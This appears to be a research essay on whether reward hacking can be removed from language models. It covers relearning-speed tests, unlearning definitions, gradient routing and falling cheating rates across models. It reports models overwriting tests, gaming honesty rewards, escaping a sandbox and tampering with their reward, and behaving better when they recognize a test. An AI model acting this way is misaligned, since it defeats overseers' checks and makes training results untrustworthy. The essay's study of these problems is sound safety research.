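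Some experiments already control for practice at answering the question. Zhou tested a version of the model that had learned a wrong answer to each question, and it learned the right answer no faster than a version that had never seen the question. Practice therefore did not seem to explain why a model that had earlier learned the right answer relearned it faster.

*Lost but not erased* looked for the source of the faster relearning inside the network by exchanging layers between speech models that had lost their first language and models that had never been exposed to it. Exchanging the early layers, which process sound before the network separates it into phonemes, shrank the gap in relearning speed the most. This result ties the advantage to particular weights, which measuring relearning time alone cannot do.

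## The case that fast return matters whatever the internals

Better controls would help explain why a behavior came back quickly, but a developer who plans to train the model further may care more about how soon it will come back. If a corrected coding model starts overwriting run_tests again after 20 training steps, the next training run could undo the correction, whether the model kept the old mechanism or just finds the trick easy to learn. On this view, a relearning test measures how much further training a correction survives.

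### When the return time matters

In an invented example, a developer puts a corrected model through 300 more steps of RL, and one of the new environments has a loophole that nobody noticed. The developer measures the exploit rate every 50 steps and stops the run if the rate is above 10%. The hack counts as having taken hold once the rate reaches 25%.

If that takes 20 steps, the first check, at step 50, comes 30 steps too late, and RL reinforces the hack in the meantime. If it takes 160 steps, the checks at steps 50, 100 and 150 come first. By step 150 the rate is probably above 10%, so the developer can stop the run and close the loophole in time.

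The developer can therefore use the return time to decide how often to check. Checking every five steps might catch the faster hack, but it would take ten times as many checks. None of this depends on what the weights contain. The reason the hack returns quickly matters more for choosing a remedy. If a never-hacked model also picks up the hack in 20 steps, correcting the model more thoroughly probably won't help, and the developer has to fix the environments instead.

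Unnoticed loopholes are a realistic worry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in April. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer.

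Failing to notice that a hack has returned could also be harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go as far in the cybersecurity simulations. But the experiment used many loopholes at once, so it is weak evidence about what 30 unnoticed training steps on a single loophole would do.

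How quickly the hack returns also matters to a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model. The customers' data may have nothing to do with the hack, so the developer needs to know how long the correction survives unrelated training. That time can be very short. In one of Guo and colleagues' models, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the refusals.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the developer can no longer check the result. A longer return time still helps people who retrain the model for innocent reasons, but it does little to stop someone who wants the hack back, because even 160 steps on a small model take little compute.

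Relearning speed is irrelevant if nobody will train the model again, and what matters then is how often the model hacks in use. It is also irrelevant if the developer plans to build the next version from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the hacking began.

### Whether the tendency has to leave the weights

It isn't obvious that a lasting correction requires removing anything from the weights. In an online forum, a researcher who develops unlearning methods argued that developers should remove bad tendencies before RL starts, because RL can only reinforce what the model already tries. A skeptical researcher replied that never attempting a hack is a property of the model's behavior, and that ordinary safety training already aims for it.

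By the argument about RL, either approach would have to reduce the exploit rate to a very low level. Suppose each RL step samples 512 answers. At the 3% exploit rate that remained after Beigi and colleagues' correction, about 15 of them would be hacks. At a rate of 0.1%, a step would still have a 40% chance of including at least one hack (1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.40). The rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for hacks to appear only once every 200 steps on average. Few evaluations are large enough to measure a rate that low.

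The unlearning researcher accepted that behavioral training would be enough if it were robust, but worried that later changes to the model tend to damage whatever makes it refuse, so removing the bad tendency would be safer. Resisting every possible kind of fine-tuning seemed too much to ask, and the realistic goal was to resist attacks that take few resources.

The skeptic doubted that anyone could say what to remove. Unlearning a set of facts starts from a forget set, but a tendency to misbehave has no obvious forget set. If developers can recognize the bad behavior, they can simply penalize it. If they can recognize it only in some settings, unlearning it there may teach the model to behave well where checking is easy and badly where it is hard. The skeptic thought developers would do better to look harder for bad behavior and repair their environments, but was open to persuasion if experiments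 showed large gains from unlearning.

The unlearning researcher replied that the simplest unlearning methods are almost the same as a negative reward. Ways of making unlearning more selective could therefore also improve penalties. The researcher conceded the risk that a model will behave well only where checking is easy, particularly if developers try to unlearn obvious misbehavior while RL accidentally rewards subtle misbehavior.

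They also discussed whether to train against bad behavior before, during or after RL. The skeptic thought that doing it before might keep the model from exploring hacks, but that later training could erode the effect. Doing it during RL avoids the erosion but may teach the model to tell easy checks from hard ones. Doing it afterwards relies on the hope that correcting obvious misbehavior also corrects the subtle kind.

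Both were interested in training that makes a behavior resist erosion by unrelated later training. The unlearning researcher suspected that such erosion happens when training has only disabled a bad behavior, since a tendency that had been removed would be unlikely to reappear by chance. In an early experiment, the researcher tried to remove a tendency to make threats. Deliberate retraining still brought it back, though perhaps slightly more slowly than with a simpler removal method.

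The skeptic has the stronger argument about what to remove, and Guo and colleagues' results support the worry about erosion. A developer choosing between the two approaches could use a durability test to find out which correction lasts longer without determining what either one does to the weights.

### Rolling back and cutting out

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on the Claude model Mythos Preview because the model had learned to hack its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic then resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

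A rollback removes whatever the model learned in the discarded days, because the restored weights predate them, but it does not make the habits any slower to learn. In the same environments, the model would presumably have relearned them in about three days, so any lasting protection had to come from the changes to the environments. The case supports the practical view because it shows that a developer can be sure a habit is gone from the weights and still have good reason to expect it to return.

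Rolling back also discards a lot of training unless someone notices the problem early. In an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to hack until late in training.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published a method for cutting the hack out afterwards. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn to hack, but mostly in parameters that they later delete. Most of the researchers were from MATS, a research training program, and one was from Anthropic. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

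1. The researchers freeze the model's weights and add two new sets of neurons to each layer, a "retain adapter" and a "forget adapter".
2. During RL, both adapters are active. If a monitor flags an answer as a hack, only the forget adapter learns from it. Otherwise both do.
3. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains by itself on similar problems that have no loophole.
4. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

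The monitor never changes the reward, so hiding its hacks doesn't earn the model more reward. The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested this on the open model Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment. In that environment, the model solves an arithmetic puzzle and returns the function that checks its solution. The monitor could detect only one kind of hack, in which the model replaces the check with one that always passes.

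Penalizing that hack eliminated it, but the model learned another. In about 26% of answers, it deleted the rule that it must use each number exactly once. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of answers during training, and deleting the forget adapter then cut all hacking to nearly zero. The model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles without loopholes was also about 16 percentage points higher than before RL.

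Deleting parameters comes closer to removal than a penalty does, but the near-zero hacking rate at the end of training does not measure how many steps on the flawed reward would bring the hacks back. After earlier fine-tuning, the starting model already hacked in 4.7% of its answers, and the deletion leaves the frozen weights behind those hacks in place.

### Falling cheating rates

News reports in December 2026 described large differences in how often current models cheat, with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheating least. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which a model cheated while working on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in one case, a model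 that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

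A low score does not show that good behavior will last. One model may score 4% because its developer fixed the loopholes before the model learned to exploit them, and another because its developer trained the hacking away. The second might return to hacking much sooner in a flawed environment. OpenAI says it improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, through changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. This suggests that some of the progress came from prevention, but it doesn't show how much.

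How often a model shows a behavior can change a lot with the setting, even without retraining. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). On a wider set of tests, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%, although the two have the same Gray Swan score.

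This was a few days' work, and its author calls it tentative. If the effect is real, it is also a problem for the developer who checks every 50 steps. A model that recognizes the check as a test may show a rate well below the 10% limit there, while its rate in ordinary training is far above the limit.

Developers don't always measure durability, even when they test new corrections. In a 2026 project, Anthropic had Claude devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, including reward hacking. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and also worked on larger models and on tests Claude had not seen. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks. Benchmark scores usually come without a durability measurement, although He, Jiang and colleagues have made such measurements on corrected models.

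### Retraining that nobody tested

A return time applies only to the kind of retraining that produced it. Yoon and colleagues' unlearned model, for instance, recovered the forgotten names when retrained on similarly worded questions but not when retrained on questions about the same authors. Ward and colleagues' penalized model learned a new hack, which a test that timed only the return of the old one would have missed. The objection is that a developer who doesn't know what is going on inside the model can't know which untested retraining will bring the behavior back.

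A developer can reduce this problem by testing with the training that is coming next. Before an RL stage, the developer could train a copy of the corrected model in a sample of the planned environments, leave a known loophole open, and measure how quickly any kind of hack returns. It would be safer to repeat this with several loopholes and problem formats and plan around the fastest return than to rely on an average, because a fast return in any realistic setting is enough to show that the correction is fragile. Slow returns are reassuring only about settings like the ones tested.

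That answer is good for a developer's own next training run. It is weaker for customers' fine-tuning and weakest for open weights, because nobody can list in advance what strangers will do with a model. To expect a slow return in those cases too, a developer needs some reason to think that untested retraining will work like the tested kind. The most convincing reason would be evidence about what the weights still hold. Evidence that the old hack was removed would rule out a shortcut back to it, but the developer would still have to measure how long the model takes to learn it from scratch.

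## The case that removal is undefined for models pretrained on the behavior

To find out whether a hack was removed, a tester needs some idea of what the model would be like without it. Unlearning research has a standard answer, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state formally. Let D be all the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so repeated training on D without F would produce a range of slightly different models. Unlearning succeeds if the models it produces have nearly the same distribution:

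Dist(unlearned models, models trained on D without F) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and τ is the largest difference the tester will accept.

A developer can train a model that has never read about an invented author, because they can list every sentence that mentions the author and leave those sentences out. But a language model's pretraining data covers reward hacking in many forms, including stories about cheats, programmers' tricks for getting past a failing test, and research papers on reward hacking. There is no version of the model that never read about cheating, and it isn't clear what a developer would have to leave out to make one.

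The hack may not be separable from general coding skill. Overwriting run_tests takes little more than knowing how Python functions and automatic tests work, and honest programmers rely on the same knowledge. If hacking is just a bad use of that skill, removing it would mean removing part of the skill. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about values. They think a model's values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably correct those values. They see more promise in unlearning for privacy requests, which concern particular records.

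If this is right, a model may return to hacking quickly just because it codes well and its pretraining data described cheating. A fast return therefore does not show that correction failed to remove something.

### How reading affects hacking

Several experiments suggest that the text a model is trained on affects how readily it hacks. If so, pretraining is more of a problem than it would be if it supplied only the knowledge needed for hacking and all of the tendency came from RL.

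In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary results from Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued training pretrained models on two sets of synthetic documents, one describing a Claude that always hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of hacking. In a Haiku model, the hacking rate on tasks such as writing product reviews rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second.

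Overwriting a test function was much rarer. After a short RL stage that rewarded only answer format, the model trained on documents in which Claude hacks attempted this in 0.09% of coding answers, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on them. More realistic training reduced these overwrites to about zero.

Another of their experiments resembles a relearning test. After training the models on the documents, the researchers used SFT to make them helpful, and all of them then showed little reasoning about reward. The researchers then trained them with RL in a simple environment that accepted hacks. Every model hacked more, but those trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about maximizing reward much more often. No earlier training had rewarded them for hacking, so this difference came from the documents. The researchers did not report how quickly the difference appeared.

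Jose and Stastny (2026) did find a difference in speed in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws in training environments. They then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without them. A tester who saw only the learning speed could have mistaken these models for ones that had learned to hack and then been trained to stop. Because the documents both described the hacks and presented them favorably, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the hacks from the effect of a favorable attitude toward them.

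The documents were meant to prevent a side effect of hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic had found that models that learned to hack in the company's own RL environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research. A training prompt that described hacking as acceptable largely prevented this. One explanation is that pretraining links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on other bad traits.

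Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could break this link in advance. The documents changed what the model said about hacking, and it kept defending the practice in debate. But after RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The same method worked when there was no earlier link to break. After reading documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, a model that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions.

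Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but not override one from pretraining. They tested one model in one environment, and the old association may be weaker in other models. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's study with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models hacked consistently in most settings, but the wider misalignment varied a lot between models and tests.

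Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward what they learned in pretraining. In their mathematical model, training on a small new dataset worsens the fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the older dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should worsen roughly a million times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model is trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another.

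Their experiments tested two predictions:

- **Resistance.** It should be easier to move a model back toward its starting point than further away. The researchers saved three snapshots during the fine-tuning of each of three Llama models and trained the snapshots on one another's answers. Training toward the earlier snapshot gave a lower loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. In one case the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward, but some of the gaps were tiny.
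- **Rebound.** A more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse.

Rebound increased with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and suggests that the examples furthest from an aligned model's predictions are the most likely to trigger reversion.

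Elasticity is another reason a corrected behavior might return quickly, since the model could be reverting to its pretrained behavior rather than to an earlier stage of RL. But untouched models seldom hack without hints, so a pull toward pretraining could also help a correction last. The rebound result may have a different explanation: models that had seen more good examples had practiced the task longer, which may have helped them learn its opposite.

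Together, these experiments support the claim that a hack learned in RL builds on tendencies from pretraining. Whether "removed" can still have a clear meaning depends on which definition a tester uses. There are four main candidates:

1. The corrected model is equivalent to one trained on data without the behavior.
2. It is equivalent to its own checkpoint from before it learned the hack.
3. It is unable to perform the hack.
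4. It has a low tendency to hack across a stated range of prompts and training pressures.

### Equality with a model trained on filtered data

A developer who had a model trained on filtered data could train both that model and the corrected model on the hack. If the corrected model learned it no faster, that would be good evidence that neither its pretraining nor its earlier hacking gave it a head start. Careful filtering can leave a model without knowledge of a technical subject, which is some reason to expect the comparison to be informative.

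It is hard to decide what to filter from the pretraining data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al.) gives the example of making an image model that has never seen Spiderman. Leaving out only copyrighted pictures of him is too narrow, because photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Leaving out comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue is far too broad. For reward hacking, leaving out only research papers about it would be too narrow, and leaving out everything about redefining Python functions would be too broad. Each choice gives a different reference model, and so a different standard for removal.

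Even a broad filter may not produce a model free of the behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the training data about AI. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

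| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the article scenarios. Random guessing would give 50%, so this figure may partly reflect confusion rather than a bad disposition. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI did much better than the filtered one, even though it was also trained on all the unfiltered material. So if the aim is good behavior, the filtered model isn't the best one to match.

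Later training also changed the effect of the pretraining documents. After the same SFT and preference training, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The tests were simple multiple-choice questions, not coding tasks that a model could hack, but the results suggest that researchers would have to train a filtered model to find out how it behaves.

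Yoon, Jun and No's standard for unlearning concerns the influence of particular data. If the remaining data is enough to teach something, a correctly unlearned model should know it too, so they would not count leftover behavior in a filtered model as a failure. A model could therefore meet their standard perfectly and still hack.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a deeper objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step uses the average effect of a small batch of examples, and they found that different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. A developer could therefore replace every batch containing an unwanted example with one that lacks it and get practically the same model, so the same weights could come from training with or without the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that developers can prove only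 that they followed a particular unlearning procedure, because the weights don't show which examples were used in training. A relearning test starts from those weights, so it can't show this either.

The formula that Yoon, Jun and No use partly avoids this objection by comparing distributions of models instead of single models. But a tester usually has only one corrected model, and training the reference models takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though their models were far smaller than the leading ones. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model can't serve as a direct reference for large language models.

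### Return to the checkpoint before the hack

Developers often have a checkpoint from before the hacking began. It shares its pretraining with the corrected model, so any pretraining text about cheating affects both. A tester can train each of them in the flawed environment and compare how long they take to start hacking. When Beigi and colleagues did something close to this, their model started hacking much sooner after correction than it had the first time, so by this standard it had not returned to its earlier state.

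The pre-RL checkpoint may already hack, as Ward and colleagues' starting model did. Returning to that state would remove what RL added but leave the original tendency in place.

A more serious problem is that full equality with the checkpoint would require the model to lose everything else it has learned since. Yoon, Jun and No accept this consequence for unlearning in general. They describe a model that improves at mathematics by training on another company's reasoning examples, used without permission. If the model must then unlearn those examples, it must lose the improvement too, unless a model trained without them would also have it. But a coding model may have learned both to hack and to write better code in the same RL run. Its developer wants to undo only the hacking, so equality with the checkpoint is the wrong goal.

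The tester could require only that the two models learn the hack equally fast. That would let the corrected model keep its improved coding ability, but this ability might help it learn hacks faster. The corrected model could then fail the test even if nothing specific to the old hack remained.

### Inability to perform the hack

The strictest of the four definitions requires that the model can't carry out the hack even when someone asks for it and explains how it works. Like Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, it works better for facts that nobody could guess than for a trick that any competent Python programmer could work out. Barez and colleagues note that models may rebuild a lost capability by combining their remaining harmless knowledge. Even their examples, such as methods of chemical synthesis, are much harder to reconstruct than a two-line function.

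A relearning test can show that a model can still learn to hack, but almost any capable model could. If the model learned the hack very slowly, the most likely explanation might be that correction had damaged its coding ability. A tester would have to check this by training the model on a legitimate coding technique of similar difficulty.

A model may also be able to perform a behavior but have little tendency to do so. Golechha and colleagues trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned those hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models without the documents. Yet they used the hacks only very rarely when the prompt contained no hints. A developer would usually want correction to produce this outcome, a model that is able to hack but mostly doesn't.

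### A low tendency to hack under stated conditions

The last definition drops the requirement about ability. A developer might call a hack removed if the exploit rate is below 1% on five kinds of prompt and stays below 25% through 100 steps of RL in each of three flawed environments. A relearning test fits this definition best because it directly measures part of what the definition requires. The developer doesn't need a filtered model or a theory of what the weights contain.

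The result depends heavily on the chosen conditions. Golechha and colleagues trained several models on documents about hacks. Two of them, both from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS series, learned to hack during RL only when the prompts described the hacks. A developer who tested only prompts that didn't mention the hacks would have called the models' tendency to hack low.

This definition also doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. A model with its old hack fully intact would pass if a strong enough refusal kept it from hacking for 100 steps. That may be acceptable to a developer who cares only about the next training run. But telling others that the hack had been removed would be misleading, since they would probably assume the claim covered conditions that nobody tested.

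Yoon, Jun and No reserve the term "unlearning" for deleting the influence of listed data, so they would not apply it to such a correction. Correcting behavior requires someone to decide what counts as bad behavior and where it must not appear, which they treat as a separate policy problem with its own standards of success.

### Removal relative to a named reference

Critics of the standard definition often point out that nobody can retrain a leading model from scratch for each test. Yoon, Jun and No reply that researchers should name the best available substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the unwanted data, and say what it does and doesn't approximate. They also recommend comparing how readily the unlearned model and this reference model recover the lost material under further training. If the unlearned model recovers it and the reference doesn't, some influence of the data remains.

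A model corrected for hacking could meet a similar standard. The hack would count as removed relative to a checkpoint if, under the same conditions, retraining brought it back no faster than training from that checkpoint first produced it. This is close to the second definition, but it applies only to the hack, so the model can keep its other gains.

Comparing how quickly a model first learns a behavior with how quickly it relearns it answers much of the argument that removal is undefined. Beigi and colleagues' model had presumably read about cheating long before its first RL run, yet it still needed 164 steps to start hacking, so reading alone can't explain why it later needed only 22. The first run must have added something that lasted, whether it was part of the hack or a more general gain in learning speed. We can therefore ask whether correction removed that addition, even if nobody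 can say what a model with no knowledge of cheating would look like.

A standard based on comparison with a reference model doesn't support any claim about the behavior as a whole. If the reference model learns the hack quickly, a corrected model can meet the standard and still relearn it quickly. Two developers could both report that they had removed a hack when one used a reference model that rarely hacks and the other used one that hacks often. A developer could also make a correction look better by choosing a reference model that already hacks.

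RL also makes "the same model without the hack" harder to define. Pretraining data exists before training starts, so a developer can leave out some documents and keep the rest. In RL, the model writes the answers it learns from, so discarding its first successful hack would change both that update and the answers it wrote afterward. Repairing the environment, discarding flagged answers and stopping before the first hack would each produce a different model, and each could arguably count as the model that never learned to hack.

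## What the corrected model should be compared with

Relearning speed means little without a comparison model, and a tester can use several. If two models differ in only one stage of training, a difference in how fast they learn the hack must come from that stage or from chance. Several comparison models, each missing a different part of the corrected model's training, can therefore rule out several explanations for why the hack returns quickly.

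### Five comparison models

The simplest comparison is with the model as it was before RL. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the corrected model relearned the hack in 22 steps, while the starting model took 164 to learn it. This comparison can show that the hack isn't easy for every capable model to learn, but the corrected model may have learned faster because of general practice with RL. It had already been through about 180 steps of RL on the flawed tests and 80 on the gold reward, and the starting model had been through none.

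To find out what the correction itself contributes, the tester can give the same corrective training to a model that never learned to hack. This works if the correction is RL on the gold reward, but not if it is a penalty on detected hacks, because a model that never hacks would never be penalized.

The tester can match the total amount of practice by training a control model for equally many steps on the same problems with the loophole closed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a similar control, although it measured hacking rather than learning speed. The researchers trained two models with RL that rewarded hacks and trained copies of them with ordinary coding RL. They then set problems whose tests contradicted the task. On one benchmark, the first model cheated 52% of the time after RL that rewarded hacks and 0.5% after ordinary RL, while the second cheated 13% and 6.4% of the time.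 Most of the cheating therefore came from rewarding hacks, but the second model cheated more after ordinary RL than before it, so the tester needs to measure the control group too.

Practice on loophole-free problems may also make a model better at solving them honestly, which can delay hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small models that solved problems honestly for a period before returning to hacking. When the researchers let fewer correct answers count toward each update, this period became shorter. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. The tester should therefore measure how often each model solves the problems honestly and choose problems on which the groups do about equally well.

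Comparing the corrected model with one that learned and lost a different hack helps separate what is specific to the old hack from a general readiness to exploit tests. The comparison model's behavior is hard to predict. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an image network on ten yes/no questions, such as whether a picture contained a red object, adding them one at a time while the network kept practicing the earlier ones. The second question took more training than the first, but from the third on, each took less than the one before. Learning a different hack first could likewise slow the comparison model when it learns the old one, and make the corrected model look fast.

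The last comparison is with a never-hacked model that starts at the same exploit rate, since RL can reward only the hacks that a model produces. *Countdown-Code* removed all hacks from the SFT data and then ran the same RL as before, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. Almost any corrected model would seem to relearn quickly compared with that model. The tester can raise a never-hacked model's exploit rate by briefly training it on a few examples of the hack, although this also teaches it a little of the hack.

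Two models with the same exploit rate can differ in how likely they are to return to hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model with a higher exploit rate than another before RL could take much longer to reach the point where it hacked most of the time.

Beigi and colleagues nearly had a rate-matched comparison. From the same hacking checkpoint, they trained one copy on the gold reward, which lowered its exploit rate to 3%, and another on random rewards, which lowered its rate to 4–7%. Using fixed examples of hacks, they also tested whether each copy could recognize that an answer was wrong, predict that the flawed tests would accept it, and explain the trick. The gold-reward copy still did all three on about 73% of the examples, while the random-reward copy fell back toward 15%, the level of an honest model. But the researchers returned only the gold-reward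 copy to training with the flawed tests. Doing the same with the random-reward copy would have shown whether understanding the hacks makes hacking return faster.

### The Anamnesis Index

Unlearning researchers usually compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training examples. Fine-tuning these classifiers on the other examples raised their accuracy on the forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model showed no such rise, so ordinary generalization could not explain the result.

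Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned the comparison into a single number, the Anamnesis Index (AIN). Let rt(M) be the number of training steps that a model M needs to come within a margin α of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Then

AIN = rt(unlearned model) / rt(retrained model)

Chundawat and colleagues suggest a margin of 5–10%. They introduced the margin because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy in a few steps but took a very long time to regain the rest.

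A value well below 1 means the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one, which suggests that it still holds some of the information. A value near 1 means they relearn at about the same pace, which is the aim. A value far above 1 means the unlearned model is unusually slow to relearn. Chundawat and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning changed the weights so much that someone could detect it.

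For example, one of their networks originally recognized a class of images with 87.5% accuracy, so with a 5% margin the target is about 83%. If the retrained model needed 100 steps to reach that target and the unlearned model needed 81, the AIN would be 0.81, which is the value they report for the better of their two methods. The weaker method scored 0.11, which would correspond to 11 steps.

Savings relative to the retrained model equal 1 − AIN, so an AIN of 0.81 is a saving of 19%. Dividing the 22 steps by the 164 steps that Beigi and colleagues report gives 0.13, but this isn't a true AIN because it uses the starting model in place of a retrained one.

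The index is unreliable when the retrained model learns very quickly. Chundawat and colleagues report two values of 211 and 212, which they attribute to the retrained model reaching the target within one epoch (a single pass through the data). More worryingly, they also report an AIN of exactly 1, the ideal score, for a network that had forgotten nothing. The weaker method had left it with 89.7% accuracy on the class it was meant to forget, above the original 81.4%. The timing may have been too coarse to separate this network from a fast-learning retrained model. Reports of an AIN therefore need to include the accuracy before relearning and the two relearning times.

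### Facts learned, never learned and learned wrongly

Zhou's experiment with invented facts narrows the difference between the models to a single association. One of the facts was that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou gave three copies of the model different histories with this fact:

- **Learned.** This copy learned the fact itself.
- **Control.** This copy learned Myrorak's registry code, and that the element of something called Dalooq is zoridium, but not the fact itself.
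- **Wrong.** This copy learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated these roles across 576 facts so that easy facts could not all end up in the same group. Of these facts, 384 were used to set the thresholds and 192 were kept for the final test. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same 3,000 or so new facts for 100 steps before retraining each copy on the correct answers.

The main experiment compared only the learned and control histories. Averaged over the early updates, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 nats more for learned facts than for controls. (A nat is the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural, so a difference of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.19.) Runs with three random seeds gave differences of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three confidence intervals were above zero.

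A second experiment added a group of facts learned with wrong answers. Correctly learned facts were again ahead of the control facts, by 0.170 nats, but wrongly learned facts were not (−0.002). Zhou points out that the competing answer may have held back the wrongly learned group and hidden a small benefit of practice at answering the question. In a study of reward hacking, a model that learned a different hack in the same environment would serve as a similar comparison, and the same problem could arise.

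The groups were not equal when retraining began, because the learned facts still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats over the control facts. Zhou had planned to wait until the models' outputs were practically the same, defined as a distance of at most 0.03 on the chosen measure. The distance never fell below about 0.042. But two models with the same history and different seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would have exceeded the limit. A tester matching two models should first measure how much identically trained models differ.

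Zhou instead adjusted for the difference by fitting a line relating each fact's savings to its remaining advantage, then using the line to estimate the savings at zero advantage. The estimated savings were positive in every fit, although reaching zero advantage sometimes required extending the line beyond the data.

Measuring gains can also understate what a model has retained. When Zhou retrained the models before they had forgotten anything, savings were −4.89 nats because the learned facts had almost no room to improve. Similarly, a badly corrected reward hacker could show only a small rise in its exploit rate because it was still hacking often when retraining began.

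### A lost first language

*Lost but not erased* trained speech models on German and then switched them to French. It compared them with models that learned only French and with models that learned English before French. The English group is the more useful comparison because those models also switched languages but were never trained on German.

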